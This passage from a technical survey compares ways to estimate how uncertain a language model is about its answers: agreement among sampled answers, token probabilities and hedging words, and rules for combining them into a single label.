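Implementations differ in how strict this test is. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) requires the probability of implication to exceed 0.5 in both directions. Lin and colleagues only require implication to be more probable than contradiction. If the classifier gives 0.4 to implication, 0.1 to contradiction and 0.5 to neither, in both directions, only the looser rule merges the two answers. Entropy figures from implementations with different rules are therefore not directly comparable, even for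 identical samples.

Any grouping also requires a yes-or-no decision about answers that overlap only partly. Lin and colleagues give the example of a question asking which city had Zeus as its patron god, to which the answers "Olympia" and "Greece" are neither the same nor completely different. The classifier can also be inconsistent, for example by matching A with B and B with C, but not A with C.

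Their solution is to skip the grouping and work from the similarities directly. They treat the samples as points in a network, with each link weighted by the similarity w between two samples. If W is the table of these weights and D is a diagonal table that holds each sample's total similarity to all the samples, they compute

L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2), U_EigV = Σ_k max(0, 1 − λ_k),

where I is the identity matrix and the λ_k are the eigenvalues of L, a set of m numbers that reflect how the network falls into clusters. When every similarity is 0 or 1, this measure, *EigV*, is simply the number of distinct answers, which is 3 for the composer. With partial similarities it can take values in between. Two samples with a similarity of 0.5 count as 1.33 meanings.

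A simpler related measure, *Deg*, uses only the totals in D. It equals 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs, including each sample paired with itself, and is 0.54 for the composer.

### Wording and claims in long answers

Differences in wording inflate any measure of variation that compares the text itself. *Jaccard similarity*, for instance, divides the number of words two answers share by the number of distinct words in both. "It was 1874" and "It was 1875" share two of four words and score 0.5. "It was 1874" and "He was born in 1874" share two of six and score only 0.33, even though they give the same year. Lin and colleagues add that the measure ignores word order and can miss a negation. Wording differences are a bigger problem in longer answers, because a model can phrase a paragraph in far more ways than a date.

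*SIMBA UQ* (2025) reports that measures treating answers as sets of tokens, such as Jaccard similarity, were the most suitable in its authors' experience. Simple token overlap may be good enough when the answers to a task have a fairly constant form.

Bouchard and Chauhan describe two alternatives that tolerate rephrasing better. One converts each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures the angle between embeddings. The other averages the classifier's probability that a sample does not contradict the response, taking each pair in both orders. The second measure suits answers that differ in detail. If one sample includes the composer's birthplace and another leaves it out, they do not contradict each other, but a test that requires each answer to imply the other would put them in separate groups.

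A single similarity score for a long response also doesn't show which claims the samples disagree on. A developer can instead split the response into claims, check each claim against every sample, and compute an agreement rate per claim. Liu and colleagues estimate confidence this way in their test of hedging. Suppose a response states that the composer was born in 1874, grew up in Vienna and studied law. If six of ten samples support the year, all ten support the city and two support the law degree, the rates are 0.6, 1.0 and 0.2. Their average is 0.6, but the lowest rate is more useful to someone deciding what to check.

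The low rate for the law degree might only mean that most samples didn't mention his studies. Suppose two samples support the claim, one has him studying medicine, and seven don't mention his studies. Support is 2/10 if those seven count against the claim and 2/3 if they are left out. According to Bouchard and Chauhan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) average over sentences and leave out the neutral cases. This avoids penalising unusual details, but it can leave very few samples behind each figure, and other samples are also unlikely to mention a detail that was invented.

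### Temperature and the wording of the prompt

Changing the temperature can substantially change the agreement rate even when the model stays the same. Suppose a model gives 1874, 1875 and 1876 probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1. The expected agreement with 1874 would be 0.60 at temperature 1, 0.78 at temperature 0.5 and 0.47 at temperature 2. A system that sends responses with agreement below 0.7 to a person would send this one at temperature 1 but not at 0.5.

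Low temperatures can therefore hide uncertainty. *HACK* (2025) used semantic entropy to identify wrong answers that Mistral models gave with certainty, and found more of them at temperature 0.5 than at 1.

At high temperatures, by contrast, answers may vary for reasons that have little to do with doubt about them. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) warns about both low and high temperatures, but its results show no clear trend with temperature. It sampled completions at each step of a model's reasoning, then compared accuracy on problems where entropy fell at every step with accuracy on the rest. The gap was 23.1 percentage points at temperature 0.3, 16.6 at 0.5 and 21.9 at 0.7, with 300 problems at each setting.

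*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) found the best results between 0.7 and 1.0. The goal was to estimate the probability that a piece of content broke a rule, and a single run of a reasoning model tended to give values near 0 or 1. Averaging several runs moved some of these towards the middle.

These results make temperatures from 0.7 to 1.0 a reasonable starting point, but a developer should fix one temperature and choose the cut points at that temperature. SIMBA UQ instead draws samples at several temperatures, so the score does not depend on any single temperature.

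Asking for only the year removes most differences in wording between answers, which makes exact matching workable. Paraphrasing the prompt can also change the answer itself. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists the input as a source of uncertainty separate from random sampling, because small changes in phrasing shift the model's token probabilities. A model might answer 1874 ten times to one phrasing and 1875 ten times to another, so repeating either prompt alone would give no sign of uncertainty. Some methods therefore paraphrase the question between runs, and their results include sensitivity to phrasing as well as variation among samples.

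### How many samples to draw

An agreement rate from ten samples is a rough estimate. Its standard error is √(A(1 − A)/m), which for A = 0.6 and m = 10 is about 0.15. Another ten samples could easily give 0.5 or 0.7. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, so 40 would reduce it to about 0.08.

Unanimous samples are also weaker evidence of low uncertainty than they seem. If a model answers 1874 with a probability of 0.9 on each run, ten independent samples will all give 1874 about 35% of the time.

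Small sets of samples also miss rare answers, which can make entropy estimates too low. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size* shows that this happens with the discrete version of semantic entropy at the usual sample sizes. The effect can be large when many different answers are possible. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) had GPT-4o write programs for 175 coding problems at temperature 1.0 and grouped equivalent programs. Average entropy rose from 1.22 with five samples to 2.23 with 30, and grew much more slowly after that.

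*Evaluating Escalation Signals* divides entropy by log k, where k is the number of samples, to make scores from different sample sizes comparable. Every score then falls between 0 and 1, but the scores still depend on the sample size. The composer example's 6:3:1 split scores 0.39 with ten samples and 0.19 with a hundred. Bouchard and Chauhan use a similar scaling but add the response to the samples and subtract the result from 1, which gives a confidence score of 0.64 for the ten-sample example. With either method, a developer who changes the number of samples needs new cut points.

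Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, measured how much extra samples help in estimating the uncertainty of models that write a long reasoning trace before answering. They tested three open models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, on 17 sets of questions, mostly multiple choice. They drew ten answers per question, then repeatedly picked two, five or eight of them at random and computed the share that gave the most common answer. The models also stated their confidence as a number. The table gives the average AUROC.

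| Subject | Agreement, 2 samples | Agreement, 5 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Stated confidence, 1 run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 | 0.713 |
| Other science and technical subjects | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 | 0.738 |
| Humanities | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 | 0.685 |

Most of the gain from repeated sampling comes by the fifth sample. With two samples, agreement can only be 0.5 or 1, so a low score is unsurprising. In the science and technical subjects, agreement across eight full reasoning traces ranked answers only slightly better than asking the model once how sure it was. Agreement across eight samples did much better than a single stated confidence on the AIME mathematics competition (0.900 against 0.664), but that set has only 60 problems.

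Del and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model may try out and discard several answers within one trace, so less of its uncertainty would appear as disagreement between traces. A test on gpt-oss-20b fits this explanation. With the same token budget, agreement was a weaker cue when the model reasoned at length than when it reasoned briefly.

### What sampling costs

A developer can draw the samples in parallel, so the delay may be small, but the developer still pays for all of them. Sampling is much more expensive with reasoning models because each sample includes its own reasoning trace, and Del and colleagues allowed up to 60,000 tokens for each.

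Comparing the answers also takes computation. Checking all 45 pairs in both directions requires 90 runs of the inference classifier, though the classifier is far smaller than the language model. Comparing each sample only with the response requires 20 runs, and matching bare years requires none. Gabriel and Wang's first-token result makes even the sampling hard to justify for short factual questions when token probabilities are available. The extra computation is easier to justify when a provider withholds those probabilities or when the answer is long.

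### A comparison of 21 methods

Ou and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison of these measures with other uncertainty methods. They tested 21 methods on five models: Qwen3 with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3. The tasks were trivia questions (TriviaQA), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and short programming problems (HumanEval). For the four small models, they applied 16 methods to direct answers and all 21 to answers given after the models wrote out their reasoning. For DeepSeek-V3, they applied seven methods that work from text, and only to direct answers.

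Deg and EigV had the best average ranks in both settings across seven metrics covering ranking, calibration and the trade-off between errors and withheld answers. The next table shows AUROC averaged over the four small models. BSDetector combines agreement among samples with the model's own judgement of its answer, and perplexity represents the average token log-probability.

| Method | TriviaQA, direct | GSM8K, direct | HumanEval, direct | TriviaQA, reasoning | GSM8K, reasoning | HumanEval, reasoning |
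| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deg and EigV (equal to two decimals) | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Number of distinct meanings | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| BSDetector | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Perplexity | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

On trivia, the sample-based measures clearly beat perplexity on average, but the results differed between models. Perplexity scored higher than Deg for Qwen3-4B answering directly (0.82 against 0.76) but lower for Llama-3.2-3B (0.61 against 0.84), so a developer who tested only one of these models would have chosen the wrong measure for the other.

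The ranking also changes with the task. BSDetector was well behind on trivia but ahead of Deg on mathematics with reasoning, for all four small models. On programming, almost every method performed close to chance. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and the margins of error are around 0.05, so most differences there mean little. The inference classifier may be part of the reason for the poor results, since it was trained on pairs of English sentences and has no obvious way to tell whether two programs do the same thing.

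Counting the distinct meanings scored within 0.01 of Deg and EigV in every column, so for a three-level label, the eigenvalue calculation is hard to recommend over a count.

Ou and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that Deg and EigV "consistently outperform" other methods. The overall ranks leave out DeepSeek-V3, the only large model in the study. On that model, Deg scored 0.57 on trivia, 0.68 on mathematics and 0.41 on programming, and BSDetector scored higher on all three, by 0.13 on mathematics. The evidence for similarity measures therefore comes from models with at most 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the ones most people use.

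## Hedging words in the answer

Hedges, also called *epistemic markers*, are the easiest of the three cues to collect. To compare responses, a developer must convert a word such as "probably" into a confidence value. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* lists three ways: let people assign a value to each expression, learn the values from a small checked set, or ask a second language model to interpret the expression in context.

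### Counting words from a list

The simplest program searches the response for words on a fixed list and counts the matches, much as Rahgozar and Mortezaagha searched for ten hedges in their screener's reasons. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used a fuller version to measure how tentative four models sounded when they explained their verdicts on personal disputes. Their score is

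stance = 100 × (confidence words − uncertainty words) / total words.

Confidence words include "clearly" and "definitely", and uncertainty words include "seems" and "perhaps". A 50-word explanation with one "clearly" and two uses of "perhaps" scores −2. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept only words that worked reliably in their texts. This is sensible because many common hedges have other meanings.

Dividing the hedge count by length suits paragraphs better than short answers. If the list of hedges includes "probably", the answer "It was probably 1874." scores −25. Adding forty words of biography changes the score to about −2.3, although the doubt about the year is the same. For short factual answers, a developer can instead record whether the sentence that gives the answer contains a hedge.

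The program should also match whole words, or it will find "likely" inside "unlikely". It should look for the longest phrases first and use each word only once, so that "highly unlikely" counts as one match.

Negated words are harder to classify because negation can reverse what a word signals. "Not sure" is a hedge even though "sure" signals confidence, and "no doubt" signals confidence even though "doubt" is a hedge. A program can check for "not", "no" or "never" in the three words before a match and, if it finds one, count a hedge as a sign of confidence or the reverse. This is crude, because "not certain" is much weaker than "certainly not". It is safer to list common negated phrases as separate entries.

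A hedging word can also come from a source that the answer quotes. In the sentence "One biographer wrote that he was 'probably' born in 1874", the hedge is the biographer's. Deleting quoted text before searching for hedging words excludes this "probably", but the word would still be counted if the sentence had no quotation marks.

Even perfect matching of hedging phrases can mislabel a claim, because a low probability is different from low confidence. "It is highly unlikely that he was born before 1870" contains a phrase that many lists would include, but the speaker is confident. Treating that phrase as a sign of low confidence would wrongly label the sentence as uncertain.

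### Asking a second model how sure the answer sounds

In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) developed the judge-model method that both Tao and colleagues and Liu and Cohan later adopted. They define the *decisiveness* of a claim as the probability a reader would assign to it being true, based only on the wording of the response. The judge's prompt includes a few scored examples.

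The examples in Tao and colleagues' judge prompt show how judging differs from counting hedging words. The examples are responses to a question about which episode of a television series shows a character changing jobs. An answer that begins "I think" scores 0.8, one that offers two possible episodes scores 0.5, and a refusal scores 0. The answer with two episodes contains no word from a typical hedge list, so a count would treat it as certain. The prompt still has a flaw, because an answer that combines "not really sure", "I think" and "may" scores 0.6, more than the answer that offers two episodes.

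Judges score single hedging phrases much as human readers interpret them. Liu and Cohan had Gemini 2.0 Flash score sentences containing 16 common hedges and compared the averages with a survey of how people interpret them. The judge's average for "probably" was 0.68, close to the human median of 0.70, and both figures for "unlikely" were 0.20. But on 800 texts of varying length, the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings was only 0.68, and for GPT-5 it was 0.55. Scoring running text with several hedges seems to be harder than scoring a single hedge.

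According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), language models put probability words in much the same order as people do but are not calibrated the way people are. A model may also give the same number every time and still be inaccurate. It is therefore safer to use a judge's score to rank responses than to treat it as a probability.

A small trained model can replace the judge. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings from 0 to 100 for 10,000 hedged sentences and trained a small model to predict the ratings. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with 14 for GPT-5 with a direct prompt. It scored a whole benchmark's answers in 1.3 seconds, while GPT-5 took 11 minutes.

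Tao, Yeh and colleagues made the test somewhat easier by discarding ratings far from the average for the intended level of confidence and using only the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three ratings. Real readers disagree more than the remaining ratings do. The researchers acknowledge that 30% and 70% are both reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple".

### Hard cases for both methods

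The invented responses below contain words that either method could misread. The last column shows how an attentive person would read each response, which may differ from a judge model's reading.

| Response | Simple word count | Attentive reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Visitors may enter his birthplace after noon." | One hedge | No doubt, because "may" gives permission |
| "It is not clear that he was born in 1874." | One confidence word, "clear" | Doubt about the year |
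| "He was born in 1874, possibly in Vienna." | One hedge | Sure of the year, unsure of the city |
| "He was born in 1874. As an AI, I may make mistakes." | One hedge | Sure of the year |

A developer can fix the second case by adding "not clear" to the list. The first case requires attention to grammar or context, so a judge has an advantage there. Dropping "may" from the list would avoid the error, but the list would then miss "he may have been born in 1874".

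The third case is difficult for both methods if they produce one score for the whole response. A judge might return a middle score that fits neither the year nor the city. Naming the claim in the prompt solves this for the judge, and a word-counting program can search only the clause that contains the answer.

A disclaimer that appears in every response raises every hedge count equally, so it can't help to rank them. One that appears only in medical answers indicates the topic, whether or not the model is unsure. Before using either method, developers can delete sentences that recur word for word across unrelated responses.

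Using a language model to find hedges also leaves some ambiguity about what counts as one. Liu and Cohan used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and in a manual check of 300 cases, 97% of the hedges it extracted were correct and it missed none. But one of their published examples treats "often" as a hedge in a sentence saying that colder oceans are often more hostile to algae, where the word describes how frequently something happens rather than how sure the speaker is.

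### Why models hedge or fail to hedge

Models rarely hedge unless the prompt asks them to. Yona and colleagues gave factual questions to five Gemini and GPT models with a standard prompt, and none hedged any answer, even when repeated answers contradicted each other.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues tested ten models on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, with and without an instruction to hedge when unsure. The instruction raised AUROC for all ten, from an average of 0.56 to 0.68. The gain was large for Claude Sonnet 4 (0.62 to 0.82) but tiny for GPT-5 (0.50 to 0.53). These figures count a refusal as zero confidence, so some of the ranking comes from models declining to answer. Under a plain prompt, the absence of a hedge is therefore very weak evidence of low uncertainty.

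Asking a model to hedge can also make it hedge the wrong answers. Yona and colleagues scored how well a model's decisiveness matched the agreement among its sampled answers, on a scale where a model that always sounds certain gets 0.5. When prompts asked for hedging, 18 of 20 combinations of model, prompt and dataset scored below 0.6, and the best scored 0.70. The models hedged some answers that they gave consistently and stated some doubtful ones without hedging.

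Training on human preferences might teach a model to leave out hedges if raters prefer answers that sound sure. It might also teach the model to hedge on certain kinds of question, regardless of what it knows, if raters like caution there.

An early study of Llama 2 supports the second possibility. Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, counted words from a published hedge list in answers from models with and without preference training. Across five question sets, the count hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Its average AUROC was 0.54 without preference training and 0.53 with it, compared with 0.69 for semantic entropy on the preference-trained models.

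The count worked much better at detecting questions that have no answer, such as which colour of iPhone Einstein preferred. Its AUROC was 0.69 without preference training and 0.75 with it, while semantic entropy scored 0.60 in both cases. At one cut point, the count caught about half of the unanswerable questions and wrongly flagged 10% of the answerable ones. Preference training seems to have made Llama 2 more cautious about a recognisable type of question but not about facts it had wrong. Llama 2 is several generations old, so the exact figures are mostly of historical interest.

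The requested format or style also affects how much an answer hedges. A prompt that allows only a letter or a year leaves no room for a hedge. A request for an encyclopedia entry tends to produce flat statements, because encyclopedias seldom contain "I think". Two answers can therefore differ in hedging even if the model's uncertainty is the same for both.

Further training can make unprompted hedges more useful. Tao, Yeh and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from Qwen3-8B and used semantic entropy to sort 200 SimpleQA questions into five levels of uncertainty. They paired each question with answers that larger models had worded to express the matching level, then trained Qwen3-8B on the resulting 8,000 pairs. When the prompt did not ask for hedging, the model's AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73 on NQ-Open, a separate set of factual questions, and from 0.48 to 0.58 on the rest of SimpleQA.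 The original model evidently had information about its own uncertainty that its default wording did not express.

### Scoring each marker by accuracy

Word lists and judges both rely on what hedges mean to people. A model might use "perhaps" in an unusual way but still use it consistently, in which case a developer could learn its meaning from a checked set. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested this idea by giving each marker W the value

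confidence(W) = right answers containing W / all answers containing W.

If a model writes "probably" in 50 answers and 35 of them are right, "probably" has a value of 0.70 for that model and dataset. Liu, Zong and colleagues calculated such values for seven models, including GPT-4o, on seven datasets covering general knowledge, mathematics, medicine and law. They then checked how well the values predicted accuracy on new questions.

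For new questions from the same dataset, the average calibration error was 0.08, about half the error of the models' own numerical confidence (0.17). When the values came from a different dataset, the error rose to 0.18. The order of the markers also changed between datasets, with an average rank correlation of only 0.21.

The markers' values largely followed the difficulty of the dataset, with an average correlation of 0.76 between a marker's value and the model's overall accuracy on a dataset. Markers that carried no information would show the same pattern. If a model added "probably" to its answers at random, those answers would be right about 90% of the time on a dataset where the model scores 90%, and about 40% of the time on one where it scores 40%.

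This also makes the good results within a dataset less impressive, because calibration error can be low even when the values don't separate right answers from wrong ones. Liu, Zong and colleagues report seven measures but not AUROC, so their results don't show how well the markers rank individual answers.

Stronger models were more consistent. The correlation between a model's accuracy and the instability of its markers was −0.88, but this is based on only seven models.

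### Scoring each marker by the model's own confidence

In May 2026, Liu and Cohan ran a similar test that used agreement among samples instead of correctness. They tested 13 models from the Gemini, GPT-5, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families on 11 datasets. Their prompt asked for a brief answer with precise hedging and at most one marker per sentence. They estimated confidence as *MetaFaith* did, from agreement with 20 samples, and counted each unclear case as half an agreement.

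They call the average for a marker its *marker internal confidence*, or MIC:

MIC(E) = (1/S) × Σ_s conf(s),

where the sum runs over the S sentences that contain marker E. If "probably" appears in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, its MIC is 0.7. Sentences without a hedge form a category of their own, and Liu and Cohan left out markers that appeared fewer than ten times.

One test of whether the values carry over compared each marker's MIC with the model's confidence in new sentences containing that marker. Depending on the model, the average error was between 0.08 and 0.16 within a dataset and between 0.12 and 0.29 across datasets. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

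Results for Qwen3-32B show how much the same hedging word can shift. SimpleQA and PopQA contain hard factual questions, MMLU covers many academic subjects, SciQ has science exam questions, and HaluEval involves judging whether a response contains made-up content.

| Marker | SimpleQA | PopQA | HaluEval | MMLU | SciQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| probably | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
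| likely | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| might | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Qwen3-32B's answers containing "possibly" on SciQ were more consistent than its answers containing "probably" on PopQA. A labelling scheme with a fixed value for each word, and "probably" rated as more certain than "possibly", would rank these answers in the wrong order. Even within a single dataset, SimpleQA, "might" unexpectedly went with slightly more agreement than "probably".

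Individual sentences can be further from the average. GPT-5 wrote that it was "not completely sure" who wrote the first episode of *Lost*, but its confidence in that answer was 0.80, compared with an average of 0.26 for the same phrase.

The markers' values are also close together within each dataset. Liu and Cohan measured this by dividing the standard deviation of the values by their mean, and got results from 0.08 for two Gemini 3 models to 0.29 for Llama 3.1 8B. The result for Qwen3-32B was 0.17, so if the markers had a mean of 0.80, their standard deviation would be about 0.14. Confidence in individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1, so the choice of marker reflects only a small part of that variation.

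The difference between hedged and unhedged sentences explains much of why the order of the markers looked more reliable. With both kinds included, the average rank correlation between datasets was at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. When Liu and Cohan removed the unhedged sentences, the correlation fell for 11 models. It dropped from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, from 0.83 to 0.33 for GPT-5 and from 0.76 to 0.03 for Gemini 3 Flash. It barely changed for Qwen3-1.7B and rose from 0.68 to 0.80 for Llama 3.3 70B.

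For most models, whether an answer contains a hedge is a more consistent cue to uncertainty across tasks than which hedge it uses. A developer without a set of checked answers for the task should probably record only whether the answer contains a relevant hedge.

Larger models' marker values tended to form several distinct clusters within a dataset, while smaller models' values had one dominant cluster. In the table, "probably" and "likely" stay close together on every dataset, and on four of the five they are clearly above "might" and "possibly". A developer with a checked set could therefore try sorting hedges into two groups, stronger and weaker, instead of giving each word its own value.

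Liu and Cohan also told four models that they had excellent awareness of their own uncertainty, which made the markers even harder to tell apart. For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread fell from 0.29 to 0.13.

### Why judged hedging did well in another study

These results seem to conflict with Tao and colleagues' 80-model comparison, in which judged hedging beat token probability. Part of the explanation, as with *MetaFaith*, is that they compared hedges with correctness, not with agreement among samples. They also used a single benchmark, so they didn't test whether the scores carry over to other datasets, which is where individual markers do worst.

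The prompts differed too. Both asked for hedging, so that request alone can't explain the gap. But Tao and colleagues also asked for a short step-by-step explanation, which the judge read along with the answer. An explanation that goes back and forth between two options gives a judge more evidence of uncertainty than one hedging marker in a brief sentence.

The judge's scores may also reflect more than hedging. Tao and colleagues report that the judge gave high uncertainty to responses that ignored the instructions, and many of those responses were wrong. This raised the AUROC of judged hedging most for the weakest models. It was 0.763 for Qwen3-0.6B but only 0.705 for the much larger Qwen3-32B. Tao and colleagues excluded another 17% of responses, on average, as unusable.

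Another possibility is that the judge, Llama 4 Maverick, detected wrong answers. It was prompted to go by the response alone, but it has far more factual knowledge than a model with 0.6 billion parameters and could have used it anyway. Tao and colleagues checked the judge on statements it could not verify, such as whether someone's cousin has a vegetable garden. That shows whether it can interpret hedges, but not whether its factual knowledge affects its judgement of answers to real exam questions. Hiding the chosen option from the judge would be a simple way to check.

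The later study by Tao, Yeh and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the 80-model comparison, makes this suspicion more plausible. It used short factual questions and replaced the judge with the small model trained on human ratings, which is much less able to check facts. Perplexity ranked answers better than requested hedging in all eight comparisons across three open models. On SimpleQA, for example, perplexity scored 0.78 and hedging 0.70 for Qwen3-235B-A22B, and 0.71 and 0.56 for gpt-oss-120b. Hedging, however, had the lower calibration error in all eight comparisons.

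The change of task could also explain the reversal, because short answers dilute the average token log-probability less than the explanations in the 80-model comparison did. For a three-level label on short factual answers, where ranking matters most, token probability therefore looks like the better of these two cues if the provider returns it.

### Hedges in reasoning traces

Reasoning traces often contain words such as "wait" and "maybe", which a word list would count as signs of doubt. Suppose a trace contains "Maybe 1875. Wait, that was his baptism, so he was born in 1874." Here the model writes "wait" when it corrects a mistake, so the final answer may deserve more trust. In another trace, the model might write "wait" several times and never settle the question.

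A raw count of hedging words also grows with the length of the trace. Dividing by the number of words corrects for this but still counts resolved and unresolved doubts equally. Counting only the hedges in the last part of the trace may help, since doubts expressed there are less likely to have been resolved.

A judge model can make this distinction more directly. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people examine 100 traces from reasoning models for signs that the model had checked its conclusion. The raters separated strong checks, which could have changed the verdict, from weak ones that were only surface hedging. They agreed on a check's strength in 89.5% of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched human labels in 85%. Because the traces concerned moral disputes with no agreed right answer, the study can't show whether strong checks lead to more accurate answers.

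Reasoning may still improve the hedges in the final answer. Tao, Yeh and colleagues tested GPT-5 on SimpleQA and found that its hedges were more reliable with about 1,000 reasoning tokens per question than with none, whether or not the prompt asked for hedges. A developer can therefore start with hedges in the answer and add those in the trace only if they help on a set of checked answers. Liu and Cohan turned reasoning off wherever they could, so their findings may not apply to answers that follow a long trace.

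### Hedging in other languages

A translated word list will miss many hedges because languages express doubt in different ways. In German, "Er dürfte 1874 geboren sein" means that he was probably born in 1874. The hedge is a form of the verb "dürfen", which usually expresses permission, so it is ambiguous in the same way as the English "may". Turkish can use the verb ending "-miş" to show that the speaker has only heard or inferred something, and a program that searches for separate words would miss it.

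A judge model that handles the language well can avoid the matching problem, but the model that wrote the answer may hedge less reliably in that language. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) cites evidence that models' stated confidence is less well calibrated in languages with little training data, such as Hindi and Amharic. That evidence is about stated confidence in general, so it may not apply to hedging words.

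Liu, Zong and colleagues studied only English markers, and Liu and Cohan leave other languages and cultures to future work. Since a marker's value varies even between English datasets, a developer shouldn't assume that it will stay the same in another language. Each language needs its own checked set, with native speakers reviewing the hedge list or a sample of the judge's scores.

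## Combining the three cues

A developer who has measured all three cues still needs a rule to combine them into one label. The composer example, with invented cut points, shows how much the choice of rule matters. Agreement of 0.8 or more counts as low uncertainty, agreement from 0.5 up to 0.8 as medium, and anything lower as high. The same limits apply to the exponential of the average token log-probability. A response with no hedges counts as low, one with a single hedge as medium, and one with more as high.

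The answer "It was probably 1874." rates as medium uncertainty on all three cues, with agreement of 0.60, an exponential of 0.71 and one hedge. Deleting "probably" while keeping the same ten samples leaves agreement at 0.60, but it raises the exponential to 0.82 and removes the hedge, so two of the three cues now indicate low uncertainty.

### Five combination rules

A *majority vote* takes the label that most cues give. It assumes the cues are about equally reliable and tend to be wrong on different answers. It also ignores degree, so agreement of 0.51 counts the same as 0.79. If the three cues all give different labels, there is no majority, and a developer can use medium instead.

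Labelling an answer by its *worst cue* makes sense if any sign of doubt deserves a check and false alarms do little harm. But the false alarms from each cue add up. If each of the three cues wrongly flags 10% of right answers, independently of the others, this rule flags about 27% of them.

A *weighted average* is suitable only if the scores are on a common scale and strong evidence from one cue can make up for weak evidence from another. Bouchard and Chauhan, for example, put every score on a scale from 0 to 1 and tune the weights on graded responses. A *product* gives more influence to extreme values, because one factor near 0 pulls the result towards 0 whatever the others are.

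The remaining option is to fit a classifier, such as a logistic regression, on a checked set. It can learn how much each cue adds to the others, but this approach relies on future questions resembling the checked ones.

The table applies the four rules that need no fitting. For the average, an answer's hedge score is 1 if it has no hedges, 0.5 if it has one and 0 if it has two or more.

| Rule | "It was probably 1874." | "It was 1874." |
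| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | Medium | Low |
| Worst cue | Medium | Medium |
| Equal-weight average | 0.60, medium | 0.81, low |
| Agreement × exponential | 0.43, high | 0.49, high |

The product comes out high both times because multiplying two numbers below 1 gives a smaller number. It needs cut points of its own.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The majority label fell from medium to low, although the samples and the probability of the year stayed the same. The word "probably" changed two votes because it is a hedge and because its own low probability of 0.40 lowered the average over tokens.

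A developer can remove this overlap by using the probability of the year alone. That probability is 0.55 in both versions, so the majority label is medium with or without "probably".

The agreement rate and the token probability also overlap, though less obviously. At temperature 1, the agreement rate estimates how often the model answers 1874, and for a bare one-token answer the token probability is that same quantity, which is why the values in the example, 0.60 and 0.55, are close. Two medium votes from these cues are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to two. The cues differ when the model can word the answer in many ways or reasons before it answers.

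A simple model shows how quickly overlap reduces the value of extra cues. Suppose each of k cues equals the true uncertainty plus an error of the same typical size, and any two errors have correlation r. Averaging the k cues is then as good as averaging

k / (1 + (k − 1) r)

cues with independent errors. With three cues and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.5 cues. Gabriel and Wang's gain of only 0.021 AUROC from adding agreement to first-token confidence fits this picture.

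### What disagreement between the cues can mean

Suppose the response is hedged but all ten samples give the same answer, 1874. The model may hedge out of habit, encouraged by the prompt or the topic, in which case the hedge is weak evidence about whether this answer is correct. The model may also be repeating a common mistake, in which case the hedge is the only warning. Without a set of answers already checked for correctness, there is no good way to tell which explanation is right.

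Refusals produce the same pattern. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found that when Llama 3.1 consistently declined to answer a question, its responses had highly uncertain wording but low semantic entropy. Semantic entropy is low because ten samples of "I don't know" all mean the same thing, so a system should separate out refusals before combining the cues.

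The opposite pattern, an unhedged response whose samples disagree, is more worrying. Ji and colleagues found a large group of wrong answers with this pattern. Since models rarely hedge unless the prompt asks them to, a missing hedge shouldn't cancel out disagreement among samples.

Token probability can also conflict with agreement. If the probability is high but the samples differ, agreement is the safer guide, because each answer may have a high probability only because the reasoning before it had already settled on that answer. When the samples agree despite a low probability, the probability may just be spread across different wordings of the same answer.

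A single label hides all of these patterns, so it is worth storing the three values next to it.

### Votes, averages and linear models compared

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues tested several of these rules on 19 uncertainty scores at once in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025). They used 100 checked answers to rescale the scores or fit a model. The table shows how well each rule ranked the answers of Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, where 0 is random order and 1 is perfect.

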